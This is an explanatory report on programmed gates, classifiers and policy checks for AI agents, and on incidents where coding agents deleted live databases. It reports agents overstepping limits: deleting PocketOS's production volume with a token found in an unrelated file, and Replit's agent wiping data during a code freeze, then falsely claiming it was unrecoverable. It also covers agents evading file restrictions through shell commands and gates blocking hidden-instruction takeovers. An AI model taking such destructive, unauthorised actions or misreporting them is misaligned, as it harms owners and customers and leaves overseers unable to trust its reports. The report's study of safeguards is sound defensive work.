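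Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, five times on each task, and it succeeded in 29.6% of runs. In 78% of the failures, the records were wrong although no tool had returned an error. The agent may then tell the customer that everything went well, and the airline gets no sign that anything needs correcting. Some of these silent failures probably involved no forbidden action, since an agent that picks the wrong flight or omits a required change also leaves wrong records and no error.

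Running the agent again would be a poor remedy. The agent succeeded in all five runs on only 4 of the 50 tasks, so one success is weak evidence that it would handle the same request correctly next time. A real airline would also run the agent once per customer, and would have no error message to indicate when a retry was needed.

### One cancellation, checked against the records

A gate can stop such a cancellation because it reads the records before the tool runs. It is a function of three inputs:

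g(tool name, arguments, current records) → allow or reject

Suppose a customer with an economy ticket says she booked it this morning and wants to cancel. The policy allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and the agent accepts her claim without checking it. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool with her reservation number. The gate looks up that number and finds that she booked three days ago, has no insurance and holds a fare that gives her no other right to cancel. It rejects the call before the tool runs. The agent receives the reason in place of the tool's usual result and can explain the refusal or look for a permitted alternative. If she had booked that morning, the gate would have let the call through unchanged.

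One of the benchmark's tasks involves a customer who lies in this way. Reddy and colleagues report that agents using gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 succeeded at this task in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most 1 in 16 without them. They argue that better prompting could not help, because the model already has the rule and the customer has given it false information. That seems too strong, because the agent can read the same records as the gate. An instruction to look up the booking time before every cancellation might have helped, but they did not test one.

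### What four gates changed

The experiment used four gates. The cancellation gate works as described above, and the baggage gate checks changes against the rules on free bags. The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of travellers, which the policy never allows. The last gate stops the agent from changing a record it has not read.

| Agent | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
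|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The gain for gpt-4o-mini was almost identical in the repeat, which makes luck in individual runs an unlikely explanation. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on new requests. Tripling the runs also hardly narrowed the interval, because the tasks stayed the same and the interval mostly reflects differences between them.

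Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. On those tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 13 tasks instead of 4.

Many silent failures remained, however. Without gates, these failures made up about 55% of all runs, so the 12-point gain removed less than a quarter of them at best. A gate can also stop the wrong action without leading the agent to the right one. On one task, gpt-4o-mini kept proposing calls that the gate rejected and failed all five times.

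Part of the gain may come from a reminder. The rejection message identifies the rule the agent has just broken while it can still choose another action, much like the red outline around duplicate hospital orders. Testing a gate that rejected calls without giving a reason would separate the effect of the reminder from that of the block. Reddy and colleagues did not test such a gate or a prompt that stressed the four rules, so nobody knows how much of the gain better instructions could have achieved.

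The result for gpt-5.2 is weaker evidence because nobody has repeated it and its interval almost reaches zero. Still, the gates blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs, which suggests that a much more capable model also attempts forbidden changes. Success fell on three tasks where the gates blocked calls.

The benefit depends on how often customers ask for something forbidden. On eight tasks selected because they invite violations, the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success by 30 points. An airline whose customers rarely ask for forbidden changes would gain less.

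### A gate that was nearly always wrong

A gate applies its rule the same way every time, so any mistake in the rule is repeated. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as false if the benchmark's own solution to the task included the blocked call. By this measure, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks and the passenger gate in all 9. The gate that required the agent to read a record first was right in 70 of 90, and the baggage gate in only 2 of 42 (5%).

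An airline that looked only at the overall gain would have kept the baggage gate, which blocked 40 legitimate changes. Each gate therefore needs its own test, which is fairly easy to run with a log of what the gate blocked.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but when they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by about 2 points, far less than the total gain. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. The cancellation gate is clearly the most accurate of the heavily used gates, but how much it contributed is less certain.

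### When the tool already enforces the rule

In the retail part of τ²-bench, an online shop's cancellation tool refuses to cancel any order that isn't pending and returns an error the agent can respond to, so a gate for the same rule adds nothing. As a control, Reddy and colleagues ran eight retail tasks with and without gates. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. The difference could be chance, but they trace most of it to a bug that made a gate reject corrected requests the tool would have accepted. They recommend leaving out such gates or building the rule into the tool itself.

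But a tool may enforce only some of its rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested gates on 114 retail tasks with an open-weight Google model as the agent. The share of the agent's changes that broke a rule in the shop's policy was 30.8% without gates and 6.9% with them. The gates blocked 208 calls, 84% of them because the customer had not confirmed the change. The shop's tools evidently did not check for that confirmation.

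Task success did not improve with gates: it was 52.4% without them and 50.2% with them. If an agent makes a change that the customer wanted but never confirmed, the final records can still be right, and the benchmark then counts the run as a success. Of the 239 successful runs without gates, 52 contained a violation that a company would miss if it checked only the final records.

Someone must also decide whether an action goes through when its gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let it through and recorded the error, so that bugs in the gates would not add false blocks. This is sensible in an experiment. At a real airline, an outage that kept the gate from reading booking times would let through every cancellation the agent proposed. For this reason, OpenAI recommends blocking the action instead in cybersecurity work.

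The wording of a rule can determine, without anyone noticing, whether an action goes ahead when information is missing. In Yu and colleagues' system, a rule that requires something, such as the customer's confirmation, blocks the action if that information is missing, but a rule that forbids something, such as changing a basic economy ticket, allows the action if the ticket type is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore favour wording rules about confirmation and authorisation as requirements.

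### How far instructions go on their own

The airline experiments never tested agents without the policy, so they can't show how much the written instructions achieved. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measured this for office work. It gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models 60 requests that looked harmless but broke company policy. In one, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder includes a "Team Reference Sheet" that only managers and the personnel department may see, but neither its name nor the tool's response reveals this.

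The agents violated policy in 286 of 300 runs (95.3%) when the prompt told them to get on with the job and not ask unnecessary questions. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, violations fell to 122 (40.7%). The effect varied widely between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking policy in 25% of cases and the small GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

The agents had the rules but not the facts needed to apply them, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have known that the reference sheet was restricted. The remaining 40.7% therefore does not measure disobedience. The improvement must have come largely from clues in the requests or from general caution, which can make agents refuse legitimate work. Wu and Gong also ran 60 permitted requests, but they counted only violations there, not refusals.

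A programmed check also depends on these facts. Wu and Gong built one that could read the hidden labels on documents and contacts, and it blocked 267 of the 304 violations in the runs without the policy. In a separate simulation, they randomly deleted some of the people and documents from the check's records. The share of violations it caught fell on average from 100% to 87% when a tenth were missing, and to 52% when half were missing.

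Instructions can also make matters worse. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models draft response plans for 200 real security incidents from the financial sector. The plans could include isolating or restoring a computer, both of which needed approval. Adding the rules to the prompt reduced the share of plans with an unapproved action from 54% to 47% for gpt-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rules about restoring computers may have made Claude more likely to suggest doing so.

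A fixed program then removed all 466 unapproved actions from the plans. This was almost guaranteed, because the program removed actions using the same rules that defined a violation. The violations were also less serious than a forbidden cancellation, since the plans went to an analyst for review and the models could not carry them out.

### A guard trained on violations

A company can also train a classifier to apply a written policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's cloud division, compared such a classifier with instructions alone. A model wrote requests meant to make the agent break a rule while using a permitted tool, for example by transferring more money than the policy allowed. Blocking the transfer tool would not have been a solution, because the agent was allowed to use it.

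With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 still carried out at least one forbidden call in 14.8% of these cases, and in 13.2% of those from scenario groups that the guard had not seen in training. It also rejected about 9% of legitimate requests. Without the policy, it broke the rules in over 98% of cases, largely because the researchers built the test from forbidden calls that the agent had made when it couldn't see the policy.

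The guard let through 8.2% of violations and wrongly blocked 7.5% of legitimate requests. In the unfamiliar groups, the rates were 7.9% and 5.9%. It did better than the instructions on both measures, but its false blocks would still be a burden. If the online shop's 10,000 monthly actions resembled the test cases, the guard would let through about 4 of the 50 harmful ones and stop about 740 legitimate ones. Instructions alone would let through about 7 and stop about 870. Ordinary requests are probably easier to judge than the test cases, so there should be fewer false blocks in practice.

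Training made the guard more accurate but also stricter. Before training, the same model let through violations in 19.6% of the familiar cases but wrongly blocked only 3.6% of legitimate ones. False blocks also accumulate over long jobs. On another benchmark, where jobs averaged about 15 calls, the trained guard blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 jobs that had followed the rules throughout.

Shang and colleagues tested the guard only on calls from an agent that had not seen the policy. A company would probably use the guard with an agent that had seen it, and the results don't show how often those two would miss the same violations.

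### Percentages of different things

The percentages from Amazon's test and from Wu and Gong's measure different things, so they don't show that instructions work three times as well in Amazon's test.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Policy in the prompt | With a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Gong | Risky office requests that ended in a violation | 40.7% | Not reported |
| Shang and colleagues | Requests meant to cause a violation in which at least one forbidden call ran | 13.2% to 14.8% | 7.9% to 8.2% |
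| Barbieri and colleagues | Response plans with at least one unapproved action | 47% and 87% | Near 0% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Changes to bookings that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Changes to orders or accounts that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |

Three forbidden changes in one conversation count once in Amazon's test and three times in the airline figures. The tests also differ in how strong the models are, how strongly the requests encourage violations and whether the agent can find the facts it needs. The percentages don't estimate how often agents break the rules in ordinary work, because researchers chose or wrote many of the requests to invite violations.

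The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and the same conversations give very different violation rates depending on how one reads that requirement. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the agent's changes broke a rule. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, 36.8% did. With the gates, the rate is 2.6% on either reading.

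Adding a safeguard can also change the denominator. The airline agent made 353 changes without gates and only 116 with them, because the gates refused many of its attempts. Violations fell from 234 to 3, a larger drop than the percentages show. The fairest comparisons are therefore between conditions within a study, though even these require some caution because each team designed the check it tested.

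### Rules a program can decide

Shang and colleagues trained their guard for policies that exist only as text, and note that a company that has a complete programmed check can use it directly. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, a paper from IBM Research, Baracaldo (2026) argues that a program can enforce precise rules, such as who may access a database, but that vague ones, such as a ban on flattery, have to rely on a model's judgement. Baracaldo calls leaving a precise rule to the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, and blames it for a coding agent's deletion of a production database. Baracaldo argues from security practice and reports no experiment, but the airline results support the argument.

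For a gate to decide a rule, the answer must follow from the proposed call and the records available at that moment. Many rules meet this condition only in part:

| Rule | Can a gate decide it? |
|---|---|
| The number of passengers may not change | Yes, by comparing the request with the reservation |
| A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking | Yes, if the booking time is in the records |
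| Staff documents may go only to the personnel department | Only if the records label both the document and the recipient |
| The agent must explain a change and get the customer's agreement | It can look for a "yes", but can't judge the explanation |
| The agent must not flatter the customer | No |

A company can split a mixed rule, using a gate to require the customer's "yes" and a classifier or a person to judge whether the explanation was fair. It can also replace a vague rule with a precise one, but this changes what the rule covers. Baracaldo gives the example of a list of forbidden words. A program can enforce the list perfectly and still miss hateful messages that avoid those words. Baracaldo suggests combining the list with a classifier.

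When a gate can check a rule, a model's judgement may add little. Yu and colleagues also tried having a language model read the whole airline conversation before each change. Task success did not differ significantly between this method and the gates, but the conversations took 74% longer. With a smaller model as the judge, the agent completed tasks less consistently than with the gates.

### Translating a policy into gates

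Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time, and the gates need revising whenever the policy changes, so several research groups use language models to translate policies into checks. In Yu and colleagues' system, a model reads each sentence of the policy five times and proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions that a program can test. For example, it turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the ticket is basic economy. A program then repairs or rejects faulty proposals and keeps the rules that recur in most readings.

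The translation produced many faulty rules. The retail policy tells the agent to verify the customer's identity first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was verified, including the two lookup tools needed for verification, so no conversation could have continued. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could even check a flight's status. Structural faults of this kind affected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off the automatic repairs in a separate test, 8 of the 14 finished airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

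A program can find these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, but this comparison can't show whether the rule matches the policy's meaning. For example, the model turned a telephone company's instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests that the agent made in successful runs.

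The replay did not catch subtler errors. The airline lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin as long as they keep the same flights, but the translated rule blocked these upgrades too. When the researchers checked 228 blocked calls against their hand-written reference rules, those rules also blocked every call. The comparison could not reveal the upgrade error because the reference rules contained the same mistake.

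Missing rules are harder to notice than faulty ones because they never block anything. The model generated no rules for 2 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 4 of the retail policy's 12. Some of these sections may contain nothing a gate could enforce. But 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations involved two rules that the translation had left out, which covered where refunds may go and exchanging an item for itself.

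A rule can also work as designed and still be too strict to use. Yu and colleagues wrote a security policy for a simulated office chat system, and the resulting gates blocked messages to any channel or person the user had not named. The gates stopped every attempt to take over the agent with hidden instructions. They also reduced the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because much of its work involved people and channels it had to find by reading. In a travel-booking test, similar gates reduced the completion rate only from 75% to 70%.

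On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded in 47.6% of runs with the translated rules and 42.8% with the hand-written ones, so automatic translation may be good enough to save most of the work. A reviewer would have only ten rules to check for the whole airline policy, each stored with the sentence it came from. But the basic economy rule matches its sentence, so a reviewer who compared only those two could miss that another sentence in the policy permits cabin upgrades.

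## Production databases deleted by coding agents

Railway hosts other companies' software. Until April 2026, its command for deleting stored data carried out any well-formed request, just as the airline benchmark's cancellation tool did. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent used that command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software runs car rental businesses. Nine months earlier, an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted live data during a declared freeze on changes. Both agents had the access to delete the data, despite instructions that should have prevented them from doing so.

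### One command in April 2026

The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. It gives one side of a dispute, since Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, the maker of the coding tool he used, and had contacted lawyers. But Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches his on the access token, the command and the immediate deletion.

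The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, PocketOS's test environment. When a credential did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which stores a database. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to his Railway account. The agent sent Railway one command with the token and the volume's identifier. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

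The last column of the table is inference, since nobody has rerun the incident with the missing constraints in place.

| Step | Reminder present | Constraint absent | What the constraint would probably have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides to delete a volume | Written rules against guessing and against destructive git commands | A rule, enforced by software, that a person must approve changes to infrastructure | Held the command until somebody reviewed it |
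| It finds a token in an unrelated file | The same written rules | Live credentials stored where the agent can't read them | Left the agent unable to delete the live volume |
| It uses a token made for web domains | None; Crane says Railway gave no warning about the token's powers | A token that can change only domains | Made Railway refuse the command |
| Its work in staging reaches live data | The same written rules | A credential that works only in staging | Limited the damage to test data |
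| Railway deletes the volume | None; Railway asked for no confirmation | Delayed deletion | Let Crane cancel it |
| The backups disappear too | A line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups | Backups that the same command can't reach | Let Crane restore recent data himself |

### How much the missing constraints would have helped

The written rules were weaker than Crane suggests. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive git commands, such as a force-push, unless the user asks for them. It did not cover the deletion, because git is version control software and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely, as written policies did for the office agents, but Railway would still have executed the command.

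Cursor's own checks may not have helped much either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that Cursor had no default filter on shell commands, and that users could write patterns only for commands they wanted to allow. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. If someone did click "allow", the approval prompt also failed to prevent the deletion.

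Crane claims that every Railway token has full permissions and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

They may both be partly right. Abdelwahab lists limits on where these tokens work but describes none on what they can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, a token confined to that service could probably still have deleted the live volume. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have been used to manage those domains. The domain task needed a token limited by type of action, which is one of the changes Crane demands.

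Keeping the token away from the agent would also have prevented the deletion. On Railway's forum, sungkhum raised the incident in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another user replied that customers should be fine if they don't leave a live key in a random file. That advice is good, but it is still a reminder, and Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete volumes.

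Delayed deletion is the constraint most likely to have saved the data, because it doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the right token. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted in the web dashboard, but it erased volumes deleted through the API immediately. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the same delay on API deletions would have left nearly two days to cancel. Citigroup had a similar gap, with a hard block on basket size in New York but none in London.

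A prompt to type "DELETE" would have been a much weaker safeguard, since an agent can type the word as easily as it can send the command. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message or email. The message would have reached someone who had not asked for any deletion, and who would have had more reason to be suspicious than most approval prompts give.

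### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, and many headlines repeated the word "confession".

The reply is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model answers such a question by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation. By then, the conversation presumably included the rules, the command and a complaint from an upset founder. The reply can be accurate about actions that can be checked in a log, such as whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but its claim to have "guessed" can't be checked that way. Nor is the explanation evidence that a better rule against guessing would have prevented the deletion.

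Replit's agent produced a similar confession in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it said it had panicked when it saw empty query results and had ignored instructions to wait for human approval. It also falsely told the user that he could not restore his data.

### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

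Railway restored the data within days. Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all of it back, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another location for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that the command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but he doesn't say which copy Railway used.

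PocketOS therefore had a backup beyond the agent's reach, but Crane didn't know about it and could not restore it himself. Such a backup can prevent permanent loss and still leave a weekend of disruption. The disruption might even have been worse if Crane had waited for that backup instead of restoring the old copy.

Railway made two changes that don't depend on anyone's attention. Deletions through its API are now also delayed by 48 hours, as is the removal of a volume's backups. Tom's Hardware lists several other measures, including a reassessment of token permissions. For permissions, Abdelwahab promises only to make it clearer what access each token gives. That would be a reminder, and a hurried developer might still choose the broadest token because it is sure to work.

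Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's server for AI tools, which Crane had criticized for using the same permissions as the token. Abdelwahab says users choose which workspaces and projects an agent can reach, access expires quickly, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool, as the airline agents did when they cancelled bookings, and the server doesn't stop an agent from using an old token left in a file.

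The 48-hour delay covers the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with the database's password could erase every record without deleting the volume, and the delay would not bring the records back. Point-in-time recovery, which returns a database to its state at a chosen moment, covers this case. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced an early-access version for MySQL, a common type of database. It also announced isolated virtual machines in which coding agents can work. Railway did not present either as a response to PocketOS. Users can connect these machines to the network that holds their existing databases, so the isolation depends on the settings they choose.

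### Replit's code freeze in July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune, drawing on his social media posts, reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent could still delete the data, so the freeze was evidently an instruction that did not change the agent's permissions.

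Lemkin restored the data manually, despite the agent's claim that this was impossible. He told Fortune that he should have challenged that claim. An owner who had believed it might have given up on recoverable data, so checking the backups directly after a deletion is safer than asking the agent that caused it. The harm was smaller than at PocketOS. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data was real but the application was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

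At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live application, according to heise online. A coding agent needs to change test data, so Replit's agent also had to have permission to change customers' data. An access token limited to test data would have been hard to add until Replit separated that data from customers' data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones (NDTV). He also said users could already restore a whole project from backups with one click (The Stack). Replit first released the separation in beta (Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*). It later added a Plan Mode, in which users can discuss work with the agent without it changing any code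 (PulseAugur). Plan Mode enforces part of Lemkin's freeze, but only while the user stays in that mode.

### The separation Replit built

Replit's agent now works on a development database and can't modify the live one, according to the company's documentation. It reads live data from a separate read-only copy. If it ignores or misunderstands an instruction, it can still ruin the development database, but it doesn't have the command it would need to delete customers' records. Railway's main fix, in contrast, still allows the delete command but gives the owner time to reverse it.

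Some of the agent's changes, such as adding or removing a column, still have to reach the live database, and they take effect when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test the application on a temporary copy of the live system, and waits for approval. Like any approval step, this one can fail. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing drops the column's data. But the test copy gives the user evidence that a one-line command doesn't, because missing records should be visible there before the change affects customers.

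If a user removes an entire live database, Replit keeps it for seven days, compared with Railway's 48 hours. Recovery is less convenient on Replit because the user has to contact support.

The separation applies to databases that Replit manages. A developer can also connect an application to an external database by adding the database's password to the project's stored secrets. If that database is live and the agent can use the password, the agent could probably delete data there as it did in July 2025. An older system left another gap because a copied application used the original's database, so the two projects and their published versions shared the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

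Separating development and production databases also slows some work. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a discussion on Replit's forum, a user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" during fast development and asked how to go back. One reply suggested pointing the live application at the development database, which would have given the agent access to live data again. Another suggested having the agent write a script that copies development data into the production database. Either workaround would leave the databases nominally separate but remove most of the protection.

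Grigorev, the owner of another deleted database, made similar repairs. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of his company, DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev had paid for faster support. He then added backups in more places, daily tests that they could be restored, and deletion protection in his cloud settings, none of which changed the agent. The daily tests matter because a broken backup can go unnoticed until somebody needs it, as can a faulty hard block that rarely triggers.

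### What 290 reports of file damage add

Three deletions that made the news can't show which failures are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers more cases, drawing on 290 public reports about 13 coding tools from February 2024 to March 2026. It studies files on users' own computers, so it helps explain how agents fail but doesn't count cases like PocketOS. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate a possible attack and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

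The researchers assigned causes to the reports, and one report can have several:

| Cause | Reports out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Coding tool's safeguards failed or didn't fit the work | 218 |
| Model took a wrong action, ignored instructions or obeyed an attacker | 168 |
| User's approval was missing or uninformed | 105 |
| – approvals switched off | 80 |
| – approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

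An instruction that the model did not follow was a contributing factor in 56 reports. In 28 of them, the instruction was no longer in the text available to the model, so the model could not have followed it. Fortune's and Crane's accounts do not indicate that this happened to Lemkin's freeze or PocketOS's rules.

Approvals were switched off in 80 of the reports, or 28%, but this share doesn't measure how dangerous the setting is. Anthropic found that about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approvals off. If that were true of all 13 tools, roughly the same share of reports would have approvals off even if the setting made no difference. The comparison is crude because the reports cover other tools and earlier years, and some people may not have mentioned their settings.

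Enforced constraints also failed often. In 77 reports, the tool restricted its built-in file functions but left shell commands as a way around those restrictions, the same kind of gap as Railway's two routes to deletion. In 41 reports, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or allowed damage to files inside it, and repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led some users to turn it off. In 2026, misconfigured technical boundaries let Anthropic's models reach real organisations during tests.

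The reports also suggest that a 48-hour undo period would probably have been long enough to reverse most accidental deletions, although people are more likely to report damage they noticed quickly. Where the researchers could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did, typically because an attacker had silently copied passwords or keys, which no undo can reverse. Yet some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases with a known outcome.

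The researchers propose moving control from the agent to the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. The filesystem would record what each command changed, make those changes reversible, and stop the agent from reading sensitive files without permission. Their system, YoloFS, keeps changes provisional until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. In their own tests, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three stayed provisional for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The later test by Wu and colleagues had much less favourable results, but it relied on the agent alone to undo the damage.

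YoloFS might have interrupted the agent in the PocketOS incident when it tried to open the file containing the token. YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads certain files, such as those in the home directory, so the user might have seen a request to open a file unrelated to the task. If the file was inside the project, the agent would probably have read it without a prompt. Once the agent had sent the command to Railway, no filesystem on Crane's computer could have reversed it, and only Railway could have delayed the deletion.
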